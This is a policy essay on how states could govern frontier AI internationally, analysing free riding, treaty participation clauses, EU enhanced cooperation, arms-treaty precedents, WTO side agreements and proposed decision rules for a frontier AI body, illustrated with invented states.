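Like a technical standard, a common testing method becomes more useful to each state as more states adopt it, so states need to coordinate but have little reason to cheat. A duty to pass a test before release is a harder case. If a company in Estmark publishes the weights (the numbers that make a model work) of an untested model, users everywhere can copy, modify and run it, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out. The other states could try to block a model that runs only on the company's servers, but they could not recall published weights.

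Limits on dangerous development come closest to a weakest-link good. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that states with weak rules or little technical capacity can become sources of harm to well-regulated ones. But Delvia has no frontier companies, so it complies with a limit on training by doing nothing. Protection therefore depends on the lowest effort among the states where dangerous development could take place. That group is small today, but it would grow if companies could move to Delvia.

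### Objections to the classification

Even among developer states, the weakest-link formula exaggerates the damage from one state's opt-out. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all economically relevant work. If Arland and Estmark each carry that risk independently and both race, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.85², or about 28%. If only Estmark races, it is 15%. Arland's restraint therefore nearly halves the risk, although under the strict formula it would achieve nothing. A catastrophe anywhere harms everyone, but risks from different places still add up, so this is partly a summation problem.

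Another objection is that some AI safety work may not be a public good. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that some safety measures also make AI more capable, or require advanced AI to carry out. A government may prefer to keep such work to itself, and other states then cannot benefit from it. This objection applies to a statement by scientists meeting in Venice, reported in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, who want governments to recognise AI safety as a whole as a global public good.

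Blomquist and her co-authors also describe "privileged groups", states with enough resources and enough at stake to supply a public good whatever the others do. A great power might enforce safety standards mainly to protect itself, and the rest of the world would benefit without joining. In that case an opt-out by Delvia or even Belmar would hardly matter. But Blomquist et al. add that great powers that don't coordinate may also drive one another to race.

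### Why states leave others to do the work

Free riding means enjoying a shared benefit without helping to provide it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) found that agreements with no outside enforcer often achieve little.

Suppose ten identical states each choose whether to act. Each state that acts gives all ten a benefit of 3 but gives up 10 itself. A state acting alone would have a net loss of 7, so none does. If all ten act, each gets 30 and gives up 10, for a net gain of 20. Each state first decides whether to join an agreement. The members then do whatever is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself.

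If *s* members act, each member gets 3*s* − 10 and each outsider gets 3*s*. Acting is worthwhile for the members if 3*s* is greater than 10, which requires at least four members.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | What a member would get by leaving | Total for all ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 (they do not act) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 0 | 80 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 12 | 100 |
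| 10 | 20 | No outsiders | 27 | 200 |

An agreement with four members is stable. If one leaves, the other three stop acting, and the leaver's payoff falls from 2 to 0. An outsider has no reason to join, since its payoff would fall from 12 to 5. An agreement with five members is not stable, because if one leaves, the other four carry on and the leaver's payoff rises from 5 to 12. Economists say an agreement has internal stability when no member gains by leaving and external stability when no outsider gains by joining. They borrowed these conditions from work on price-fixing cartels, according to the literature review in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026).

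The four-state agreement produces a total gain of 80, compared with 200 under full cooperation. The six outsiders get 72 of the 80, so every state would prefer to be an outsider. The model does not predict which four will join.

Raising the stakes makes the stable agreement fall further short of the possible total. If each acting state provides a benefit of 4 instead of 3, three members are enough to make acting worthwhile, so the stable agreement shrinks to three and yields 90 out of a possible 300. If each provides only 1.2, the stable agreement has nine members and yields 18 out of 20. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, concludes that cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would bring the largest gains. Frontier AI would be such a case if its dangers are as serious as supporters of common rules believe.

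The small number depends on the assumptions. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, note that the consensus that agreements will be small came from examples with particular formulas, and they re-examine it without them. Real states also differ in size, can pay one another, and can choose how much to do when they act. The example is better evidence of why members are tempted to leave than of how many will stay.

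### A treaty that needs everyone

Negotiators can remove the temptation to free ride with a minimum participation clause, which delays an agreement's entry into force until enough states, or particular states, have joined. Suppose the treaty applies only if all ten states ratify it. If one state stays out, the other nine will not act, so it gains nothing. It gains 20 by joining, so it joins, and the total gain reaches 200.

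The clause also gives each state a veto at entry. Suppose one of the ten faces a cost of 35 instead of 10. Joining would leave it 5 worse off, so it refuses, and the other nine each miss out on a gain of 20. They would do better to pay it a little more than 5 to join. But a state whose cost is only 10 can also demand payment, and it could ask for much more than 5 because the other nine stand to gain 180 between them.

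A lower threshold weakens that veto. If the treaty needs nine ratifications, one of the ten states can refuse without stopping the others. The nine get 17 each, the outsider gets 27, and the total is 180. Each of the nine has a reason to stay, because its departure would end the treaty. But every state would rather be the outsider, so each may delay ratifying in the hope that the other nine will do so.

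The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases shows how an entry-into-force clause can shift power. The protocol needed ratification by 55 states, including industrialised states responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States, with about 36% of those emissions, declined to ratify. Although the clause required no particular state, the American refusal gave Russia a veto, because the remaining states could not reach the threshold without Russia's 17%. Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, notes that the protocol entered into force only after several participants had won concessions on their original targets.

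Another weakness is that the members may not carry out the threat. If one of the ten refuses and the treaty lapses, the other nine get nothing. If they drop the clause and go ahead, they get 17 each. A state that expects them to do this can refuse, wait and collect 27. Barrett stresses that treaty parties can renegotiate and often do. The clause is more convincing where the remaining states would gain nothing by going ahead, as with a strict weakest-link good, because they would have no reason to rewrite it. But one refusal would then also end the project.

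A frontier AI rule that took effect only once both the United States and China had joined would protect each from being the only one to restrain its companies. It would also let either country prevent the rule from ever applying by staying out. A lower threshold that could be met without either country could leave the rule without the states that matter most.

### Depth against breadth

Members can also keep a reluctant state in by asking less of everyone. In the 1990s the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom cautioned that states may have a good record of complying with treaties because most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. For deeper cooperation, the three recommended starting with a few committed states and admitting others later.

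Michael Gilligan, another political scientist, replied in 2004 that negotiators have to choose between a treaty's depth and breadth only if all members must adopt the same policy. If each can commit to a different level, a reluctant state can join without weakening what the others promise.

The table uses the limits from the earlier example of the least willing member: 0.3 for Estmark, 0.7 for Delvia and full strength for the other three.

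| Agreement | Sum of efforts | Weakest link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five, at Estmark's level | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Four without Estmark, at Delvia's level | 2.8 | 0 |
| Arland, Belmar and Corvia at full strength | 3.0 | 0 |
| All five, each at its own limit | 4.0 | 0.3 |

If the states' efforts add up, three committed states achieve twice as much as all five under a mild common rule, as Downs and his co-authors would expect. Gilligan's arrangement, which lets the others promise more than Estmark, does better still. If the result instead depends on whichever state does least, an agreement without Estmark achieves nothing, and Gilligan's arrangement achieves no more than the mild rule.

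Barrett favours a broad, shallow agreement for problems such as climate change, where each additional participant lowers the total cost of reaching a given target. But every state can join such an agreement while all of them do too little. An AI treaty with 193 members could fail in this way without a single opt-out.

States can reasonably make different commitments on funding or research, where Delvia can contribute less without harming anyone. But if Estmark sets a lower standard for pre-release testing, companies have a reason to go there. Requiring states that opt out to adopt equivalent measures, as in South Pacific fisheries, would weaken that incentive.

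### Why a developer state's exit is different

Most states have few or no frontier developers to regulate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that 15 of the 20 governments it studied, which include France, Canada and Nigeria, have provisions in at least three of the four areas it examined. But the provisions these governments have in common do not cover the companies that build general-purpose models, and ten of them impose no reporting duty of their own. If all 20 joined a testing treaty, it would have many parties but still leave out most of the leading companies.

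The rule would not cover most of the activity it is meant to control if the United States or China opted out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that how well shared tests and incident reports work depends on whether they cover the actors and activities relevant to the hazard. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI tools that analyse policy, lists "foreign free-riding" as a recurring failure in which "the decisive actor sits outside the regime". Its examples include ships registered under flags of convenience.

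Firms can also relocate to the exempt state to avoid stricter rules, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls regulatory arbitrage. A finished model is a set of files, so a company in Arland could send it to a subsidiary in Estmark and release it there untested, unless Arland also controlled the export of model weights. Training is harder to move because it needs thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and experienced staff.

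Development can shift even if no company moves, because Estmark's companies would avoid the delay and cost of testing and might win customers and investors from Arland's. Barrett calls the same effect in pollution control "trade leakage". When some countries make their industry cut pollution, its costs rise, and dirty production grows elsewhere.

In the ten-state game, suppose additional activity by outsiders cancels a quarter of what each member does, so every acting state provides a benefit of 2.25 to each state instead of 3. Four members would not act, because each would get 9 at a cost of 10. Five would act, and the group of five is stable, but the total gain for all ten states falls from 80 to 62.5 even though one more state is acting.

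How much AI development would move abroad is uncertain. A rule that delayed a release by two weeks would probably not persuade a company to build data centres in another country. A ban on training runs above a certain size would give the company a much stronger reason to move, and would give a rival government a reason to invite it.

### What trade and chip measures could change

Members can penalize outsiders, which makes joining worthwhile once enough other states have joined. In the ten-state game, without leakage, suppose each acting member withholds trade worth 2 from every outsider. With *s* members acting, an outsider then gets 3*s* − 2*s* = *s*. Once four states are acting, an outsider gets 4 but would get 5 by joining, so it joins, and the remaining outsiders follow. When all ten are in, a state that left would fall from 20 to 9.

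The members also have to be willing to impose the penalty. Trade benefits both sides, so suppose withholding it lowers each member's payoff by 2 as well. With nine members and one outsider, each member gets 17 if it ignores the outsider and 15 if it punishes it, so the members would be tempted not to punish it.

The Montreal Protocol overcame this problem by threatening to restrict outsiders' trade in ozone-destroying chemicals and products containing them. Barrett argues that the threat was credible mainly because of leakage: restricting trade kept production from moving to outsiders, so the parties had their own reasons to do it. The threat worked well enough that the parties did not need to restrict products made using the chemicals but not containing them. The protocol's fund for developing countries made the threat fairer to states that had done little to cause ozone depletion.

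A state that refuses to sell advanced chips to an untested developer loses revenue, but it also slows the development that worries it. The ozone threat was credible for the same reason. Restrictions on AI products would be harder to apply. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a proposal under which states with certified safeguards would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Software that contains AI is spreading through most industries, and customs officers could hardly tell which model had helped to design a machine. Barrett saw a similar obstacle to climate sanctions, because making almost any product causes some emissions.

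Control over chips is also uneven. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites American, Japanese and Dutch controls that keep certain chips and chip-making equipment from China. If the United States joined a frontier AI rule, it could put great pressure on outsiders. If it opted out, Japan and the Netherlands would still control some essential equipment, but using that leverage against the United States would invite retaliation, perhaps like the sanctions it threatened over the shipping charge.

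Members can also offer incentives. Ho et al. suggest that shared access to frontier AI and its benefits could encourage states to accept common rules, though they treat the incentive to participate as an open question. Access would appeal to Delvia more than to a country that already leads in AI. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider the possibility that the leading state does not want to join and its rival must make concessions. They study devices that would provide proof of how a chip's owner has used it. This would make a deal easier to check, but the leader would still need a reason to accept the deal.

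### Can a partial agreement still help?

Supporters of partial agreements argue that cooperation without every state can still slow a race or build trust. Research on climate treaties gives this some support. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* reports a model in which negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters would help, and even two or three competing treaties would reduce emissions. But the result applies to AI only to the extent that AI risks, like emissions, add up across countries.

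A partial agreement could also buy time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years, about four times as long. Scher's group works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers a halt the only acceptable answer to the danger of superintelligence, and concludes that the halt must cover all countries. Safety researchers could still use the time gained by a two-state pause, although two years may be too short to solve the problems that worry the group.

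Whether a pause survives one state's exit also depends on how the others respond. Roussel and his co-authors, some of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, model two states that each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and a catastrophe is a loss of *C* for each. In this simplified version, which uses invented winning odds, two equal states that make the same choice each have a 50% chance of winning, while a state that races alone wins 90% of the time. A winner that raced causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, and one that paused never does.

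| One state's choice | Its payoff if *C* = 1 | If *C* = 10 | If *C* = 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pauses, and the other pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races, and the other pauses | 0.63 | −0.59 | −3.29 |
| Pauses, and the other races | −0.04 | −1.25 | −3.95 |
| Races, and the other races | 0.28 | −1.08 | −4.08 |

If *C* is 1, each state does better by racing no matter what the other does, so a pause without enforcement would collapse even if both had signed it. If *C* is 30, each does better by pausing no matter what the other does, so one state's opt-out would leave the other's pause in place.

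The opt-out does the most damage at a cost of 10, where each state wants to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. If Estmark opts out and races, Arland's best response is to race too, although both would prefer a mutual pause. The rule then restrains neither state. Trust matters most in this case, and an incident channel or mutual inspections could help each state believe that the other is pausing.

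A partial pause can also backfire if the states are unequal. In one outcome of the full model, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, and the weaker state races because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a stable pause more likely. Their evidence includes expert statements and opinion polls, but a government may be less worried than its voters. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and the model leaves out the difficulty of checking whether a rival has paused.

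A state risks less by cooperating on safety research than by joining a partial pause. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that rivals can share some of this work because it gives nobody much of a competitive edge. It compares verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange. If a state withdrew from joint research, the others would keep what they had learned and would not have fallen behind by taking part. Joint work on verification would also give the United States and China a way to check each other's compliance with any limit they later agreed to.

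## What happens when willing states go ahead without the rest?

Willing states that go ahead without the rest usually get a stronger rule sooner, but the states that stay out can still affect the problem as much as before. Some members can work within the body, using its staff and meeting rooms, on a project that binds only them. Supporters can also take their proposal to another forum, where the opponents cannot stop it.

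### Enhanced cooperation in the EU

In the European Union, nine or more members can adopt laws that bind only themselves through a procedure called enhanced cooperation. Article 20 in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* allows it only as a last resort, when the Union as a whole cannot reach a goal within a reasonable period. All members may debate, but only participants vote. Under *Part Six Institutional and Financial Provisions* of the EU's other main treaty, outsiders must not impede the project, and participants must respect the outsiders' rights. The participants bear the costs, apart from the institutions' administrative expenses, unless all members agree otherwise. An outsider can join later if it accepts everything the participants have adopted by then.

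The Council can usually authorise a project by qualified majority, with the European Parliament's consent. In foreign and security policy the Council must be unanimous, so a single government can stop the others from starting.

Members rarely use the procedure, according to EU Monitor's *Enhanced cooperation*. Agence Europe gives divorce law and the European Public Prosecutor's Office as earlier examples. Another is the unitary patent, which Spain and Italy opposed because it favoured English, French and German. The others went ahead, and the Court of Justice rejected the two countries' legal challenge in 2013. Italy joined the patent two years later, while Spain stayed out. Permission does not guarantee a result, though. Eleven governments obtained it in 2013 for a tax on financial transactions but had still not agreed on one by 2025.

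### The loan to Ukraine

On 18 December 2025, EU leaders chose enhanced cooperation for a much larger project, a €90 billion loan to Ukraine for 2026 and 2027. The European Council (2025) promised that guaranteeing the loan would not affect the financial obligations of Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia, and the other 24 members went ahead. The European Parliament consented by 499 votes to 135, with 24 abstentions (Kravchenko, *€90 billion loan for Ukraine*).

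The exemption did not remove Hungary's veto. The plan needed three laws, and one of them, a change to the EU's long-term budget, required all 27 votes. This change let the EU guarantee the borrowing with its budget "headroom", the gap between the most it may collect from its members and what it plans to spend. On 24 February 2026 the Council adopted the other two laws while Hungary blocked the budget change, according to *Council of the EU approves two acts for €90bn Ukraine loan* (Vysotska and Protz, 2026). The European Parliament's research service also lists Slovakia as an objector (EPRS, 2026).

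Hungary wanted Russian oil to flow again through the Druzhba pipeline, which crosses Ukraine (Spike, 2026). This demand was unrelated to what the loan would cost Hungary. The flow had stopped in late January after a Russian strike on a pumping station. Ukraine resumed deliveries in April, and EU ambassadors approved the package on 22 April. OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, calls the resumed deliveries the direct reason for Hungary's change of position. The 24 participants then released €45 billion for 2026 (EUbusiness, 2026).

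Hungary owed nothing under the loan, so it had little to lose by holding out for oil. As with its demand over the Hungarian bank in 2023, an exemption did not give Hungary what it wanted.

The arrangement was harder to repeat in November 2026, when the leaders discussed a further loan of €45 billion, which 24 members supported. Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia wanted the same exemption again, but several participants refused. German chancellor Friedrich Merz insisted that every member share the burden. He made his approval of the next seven-year budget conditional on this, according to The Straits Times' *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall* (2026). Slovak prime minister Robert Fico called that blackmail. The loan needed only the 24 supporters, but its guarantee again needed all 27 members, and the summit ended without a deal.

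Bulgaria supported the loan but wanted to take part only in its civilian part. The Kyiv Independent's *Why Bulgaria, Czechia, Hungary, and Slovakia are complicating the latest EU push* notes that the EU would raise the money as a single debt, so it is unclear how a member could repay only the civilian part.

Germany also proposed letting a qualified majority release money for Ukraine from 2028. 24hod.sk's *Berlín chce zabezpečiť dlhodobú pomoc EÚ Ukrajine bez hrozby veta* (2026) reports that Italy, Slovakia, Hungary, Czechia and Bulgaria objected. Any of them could block the change, because abolishing the veto needs unanimity. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Ukraine-Kredit*, Italy does not oppose aid in principle but dislikes a commitment without limits on time or amount, while the other four firmly reject military support.

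A frontier AI body could face both problems if some members set up a joint testing centre. A state outside the project could block the centre's funding if it came from the common budget. If the centre's work protected everyone, the states paying for it would eventually ask why the others did not have to contribute.

### Optional programmes and flexible participation

The European Space Agency (ESA) avoids the budget problem by funding each optional programme separately. All its members must fund the agency's basic activities and its science programme, roughly in proportion to national income. Everything else, including rockets and crewed spaceflight, is optional. Under ESA's 1975 convention, a majority of members can accept an optional programme, and every member takes part unless it formally declares that it is not interested. A lukewarm member like Delvia, the invented state that objects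 mainly to the cost of testing, would therefore have to opt out formally to avoid paying.

Participants can leave an optional programme if its costs rise more than 20% above the agreed budget. ESA also gives states a reason to join by trying to place contracts in each country in proportion to its contribution. The European states that founded the agency settled their differences in a similar way in 1973, with each government mostly paying for what it wanted. France paid over 60% of the cost of developing the Ariane rocket, which Britain considered a poor investment, and West Germany led on a laboratory for the American space shuttle. Most of ESA's spending now goes through optional programmes.

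This works well for space because a country that stays out of a rocket programme hinders it only by withholding money. The same would be true of a shared AI testing centre or research programme. But under a limit on training, a state that declared itself "not interested" could carry on doing what the others had given up.

The Council of Europe lets some members act without the rest through partial agreements. If two-thirds of the governments voting, and a majority of all 46, authorise an activity, those that want it can run and fund it. Non-members can join "enlarged" agreements. In 2023 about 40 states and the EU used one to set up a register of damage caused by Russia's war in Ukraine. Hungary, Serbia and Turkey did not join that year and could not prevent it. The register collects claims but cannot pay compensation, so the participants left the harder question of money for later.

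The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) decides by consultation and consensus. Its "ASEAN minus X" formula lets some members go ahead before others, but Article 21 of its charter, in force since 2008, allows this only in carrying out economic commitments, and only "where there is a consensus to do so". For example, members that are ready can open a service industry to one another first, and the others follow when they can. The formula lets members reach an agreed goal at different times, but it does not let a majority pursue a goal that one member opposes.

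ASEAN governments have occasionally gone further without a formal rule. In October 2021 the other members kept the head of Myanmar's military government out of their summit, despite Myanmar's protest, because he had made too little progress on a peace plan. The decision resembled consensus minus one.

### Taking a treaty to another forum

When a body blocks a proposal completely, its supporters can negotiate elsewhere or ask the UN General Assembly to adopt the text by vote. States have done this with four arms treaties since the 1990s.

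| Treaty | Where it stalled | Where supporters took it | Major military powers outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | Conference on Disarmament in Geneva | UN General Assembly | India and Pakistan never signed; the United States and China signed but have not ratified; Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
| Mine ban, 1997 | Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | New talks that Canada launched | United States, Russia, China, India |
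| Cluster munitions, 2008 | The same convention | New talks that Norway launched | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Arms trade, 2013 | UN conference working by consensus | UN General Assembly | United States, Russia, India |

The mine ban shows how much faster a willing group can be. In May 1996 the parties to the weapons convention agreed only to tighten their existing rules on landmines. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return in December 1997 to sign a complete ban, and 122 did. The negotiators in Oslo could decide by a two-thirds majority, so the United States had no veto. It asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and stayed out of the treaty when it failed to get them.

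The parties have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade has almost disappeared. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013. The treaty also seems to have influenced some states that have not joined. The United States has hardly used such mines since 1991, although it supplied them to Ukraine in 2024.

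But the treaty did not restrain Russia, which has used mines extensively in Ukraine, and some parties concluded that it was too dangerous to be bound when a hostile neighbour was not. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, followed by Finland and Poland in early 2026. All five border Russia. A frontier AI treaty without the leading developer states could face the same problem, because its parties may hold back only until an outsider's advantage starts to look dangerous.

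The cluster munitions treaty followed the same path. After states in the weapons convention failed to agree on a mandate for a ban in 2006, Norway brought willing states together, and 107 of them adopted a text in Dublin in May 2008. By the end of 2023 the parties had destroyed all their declared stocks. The United States, Russia and Ukraine are not parties. All three have cluster munitions, and Russian and Ukrainian forces have used them in the current war.

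Moving to another forum can also limit what the original body can agree on. In 2011 the United States, with support from Russia, China and India, proposed a protocol to the weapons convention that would have banned only older cluster munitions. Supporters argued that it would bind the states with most of the world's stocks. About 50 states, many of them parties to the stricter treaty, rejected it because it would have legitimised weapons they had just banned. This protected the stricter standard but left the large military powers with no rule on cluster munitions. A group with a strict AI testing treaty could face a similar choice over whether to accept a weaker one that included the United States and China.

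India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty at the Conference on Disarmament, so Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. But the treaty can enter into force only after 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of them have not, including India, which can therefore still keep the treaty from entering into force.

Even so, the unratified treaty has a working network of monitoring stations, and by the end of 2025 only India, Pakistan and North Korea had openly tested nuclear weapons since its adoption. The treaty only partly explains this restraint, because the large nuclear powers had mostly stopped testing beforehand and could use computer simulations instead.

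The Arms Trade Treaty, which the General Assembly adopted after Iran, North Korea and Syria objected, has been in force since December 2014. Parties must refuse to export arms that they know would be used for genocide or attacks on civilians, and must assess the risks of other exports. The treaty's effect is modest because many European exporters already had similar rules and the United States, which supplies about two-fifths of the world's arms exports, is not a party. China abstained in 2013 but joined in 2020, so an important state can later join a forum it first refused.

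### Group agreements at the World Trade Organization

Some of the World Trade Organization's (WTO) 166 members can make an agreement that binds only them, but under Article X:9 of the WTO's founding agreement, ministers can add it to the rulebook only "by consensus". Members outside the agreement can therefore block its addition, even though it creates no obligations for them.

More than 120 members of the World Trade Organization have negotiated an agreement to make rules for foreign investors simpler and more transparent. At the 2024 ministerial conference in Abu Dhabi, they asked to add it to the WTO rulebook, but India, South Africa and Turkey blocked the request. Turkey later dropped its objection, but India did not, and the agreement was still outside the rulebook at the end of 2025.

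India argues that members never gave the group a mandate to negotiate on investment, and that adding agreements one by one would let groups set the WTO's agenda while issues that matter to poorer countries wait. The supporters, most of them developing countries, reply that India would have no obligations under the text and is denying them use of the WTO's secretariat and dispute system. India's concern is reasonable, because a rule that most of the world follows puts pressure on countries that never accepted it. But India's veto avoids that pressure by blocking something other developing countries want.

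WTO members have found two ways around the problem. About 70 of them wrote new rules on licensing service providers into their own national lists of commitments, which does not require adding a new agreement to the WTO rulebook. Some members also set up a substitute for the WTO's appeal court, which stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges. In 2020 the EU, China and others agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, and by 2025 the arrangement covered more than 50 members. They did not need American consent, because WTO rules already let two disputing members choose arbitration.

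These cases differ in whether the body's rules permit willing states to go ahead in advance. A frontier AI body that required consensus for every side agreement would let one state prevent the others from cooperating more closely among themselves, unless they left and started again elsewhere.

### How fragmented is AI governance?

AI governance is already heavily fragmented, meaning that it is divided among bodies with different members and rules. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a paradox in which frameworks multiply while only a few states consistently take part in the important ones. Western governments work through the OECD, the Council of Europe and the network of testing institutes, China has its own organisation in Shanghai, and the UN has its scientific panel and yearly dialogue.

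In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. It found that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, were party to none. Only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were party to all seven.

The 118 countries are 61% of the UN's 193 members, but the sample was bound to make exclusion look severe, because two of the seven initiatives were statements by the G7 and G20, which most countries cannot join. The sample also left out UN texts, and it predates both the UN panel and the Shanghai organisation, whose signatories include 10 African states. The main finding still holds, since the countries that wrote the early rules were mostly rich and invited few others.

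The groups also overlap. Brazil and Serbia both signed the Shanghai agreement, but Brazil also belongs to the OECD's AI partnership and Serbia to the Council of Europe. Neither has had to choose a side so far. That may change if the bodies move from principles to binding tests, because a company or government can endorse two sets of principles much more easily than it can comply with two incompatible rules.

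### One model, two tests

Test standards can conflict even if both testers are competent and honest. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous question 98% of the time. One body asks each of 200 questions once and requires refusals on at least 95%, so the model passes. Another body asks each question 100 times, as a determined attacker would, and counts a failure if the model answers even once. If the attempts are independent, the model has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of answering a given question at least once, so it fails on most of them.

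Each government could cite the result that suited it. States that trust the first test would see the second as a trade barrier, and those that trust the second would see the first as a rubber stamp. Agreeing on the number of attempts would settle this dispute, but the two bodies would need to compare methods before their results had commercial or political consequences.

Several tests can also make everyone safer if models must pass all of them. Suppose two bodies each run a test that catches 60% of dangerous models, and the tests' errors are independent. If a model must pass both tests before release, 84% of dangerous models will be caught, compared with 60% under a single test. If companies can choose which test to pass, only 36% will be stopped, because a company can still release a model that one of the tests misses.

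Markets could produce either result. A company that wants to sell everywhere has to meet the strictest large market's requirements, so it would face both tests. But a company that publishes its model's weights from a country with the weaker test faces only that test, and people in the stricter countries can still download the model.

### Several bodies or one?

Supporters of having several bodies can point to how long a universal agreement takes. Canada took fourteen months to go from an invitation to a signed mine treaty. The parties to the weapons convention began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, and by 2028 they will have spent about fourteen years on them without any guarantee of a binding result. Frontier models change within months, so five states that start testing this year may learn more than 193 states that are still discussing what counts as a test. The smaller group can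 drop a poor method without persuading everyone else, and other groups can try different methods in the meantime. A small group can also ask more of its members.

Small groups lose some of these advantages when they need cooperation from outsiders. The signatories of the Paris Declaration, for example, will need it if they want to test unreleased American or Chinese models.

Exclusion is a serious objection to going ahead without the rest. Countries without frontier companies still buy and use the models, but if they have no seat where governments write the standards, nobody has to check whether a test works in their languages or covers the attacks they face. Poorer governments also have few AI specialists to send to meetings, so they will miss more of them as bodies multiply. States with large delegations can then choose the forum where they are strongest. The Western governments that favour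 the OECD are doing this, and so is China, which favours the UN and its own organisation.

If rival blocs formed and each came to see the other's tests as a tool of economic competition, they would stop sharing what they learned about dangerous models, and each might take the other's warnings as attempts to damage its companies. The bilateral channel between the United States and China could limit that harm for serious incidents, but the two countries do not use it to compare test methods. Countries such as Brazil that belong to both groups could help if they were willing to share each group's results with the other.

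Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp weighed these arguments in a 2020 paper on whether to centralise AI governance. They thought that a single well-designed body could have more authority and spare small countries from having to follow many forums. But they worried that states would create a badly designed body and then be unable to change it, which could be worse than fragmentation. The WTO gives that worry some support, because its members cannot easily amend the consensus rule that frustrates them.

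In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, Bayer (2025) suggests one organisation of governments and companies with a single goal that every state could accept, preventing AI from causing a global catastrophe. It would leave out human rights and other contested values, and later add optional protocols for members that want to go further. Members could then disagree about most things without founding rival bodies.

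The main difficulty is that Bayer would give governments a veto over the organisation's basic ethical standards, so it would start with the same consensus problem as the others, on a narrower subject. She argues that a shared threat makes agreement easier. The American government's acceptance of narrow cooperation with China on incidents fits her argument, but it also voted against a UN panel that can only write reports.

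## Which decision rules have been proposed for a frontier AI body?

Proposals for a frontier AI body range from a council of two states that must agree on everything to a consortium in which the United States holds most of the votes. Most specify who can block a decision, but few explain what happens when a member abstains. Van Elteren and Kleshnina address abstention most directly in their 2026 research, which uses evidence from Antarctic meetings.

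Two of the invented states can serve as test cases for each proposal. Delvia, which has no frontier companies, abstains on a new safety test. Estmark, a developer state, wants to opt out of a limit on training.

### A council of two states

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence. It bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs) and requires approval for runs above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit.

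An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. All its "proactive" decisions need consensus, so nothing changes if the two disagree. A technical body manages the limits and monitoring, and either Council member can veto that body's decisions. Other parties can suggest amendments, and the Council may invite some of them to its debates, but they have no vote. An amendment takes effect as soon as the Council agrees on it. Article XIV requires only the Council's consent, although the commentary on the draft describes amendments as needing substantial support from the parties.

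The technical body would choose the new test and Delvia would have to accept it, so Delvia would have nothing to abstain from. But Delvia would not have to pay for the body's regular budget, which the Council members fund, and this removes the main reason for Delvia's reluctance.

An abstention by the United States or China is harder to interpret. The technical body's ordinary decisions apparently stand unless a Council member vetoes them, so an abstention would not block them. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can tighten a limit immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Article III doesn't define consensus, so it is unclear whether the Council can approve the change if one member abstains. Under the Law of the Sea Convention's definition, an abstention would not break consensus, so the tighter limit would stay in force.

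Estmark has no right to opt out of the training limit. It can withdraw from the treaty on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During those 12 months it must transfer its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to Council-approved control or disable them permanently. Even after it leaves, other parties may attack its facilities if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues wanted high barriers to withdrawal partly because North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

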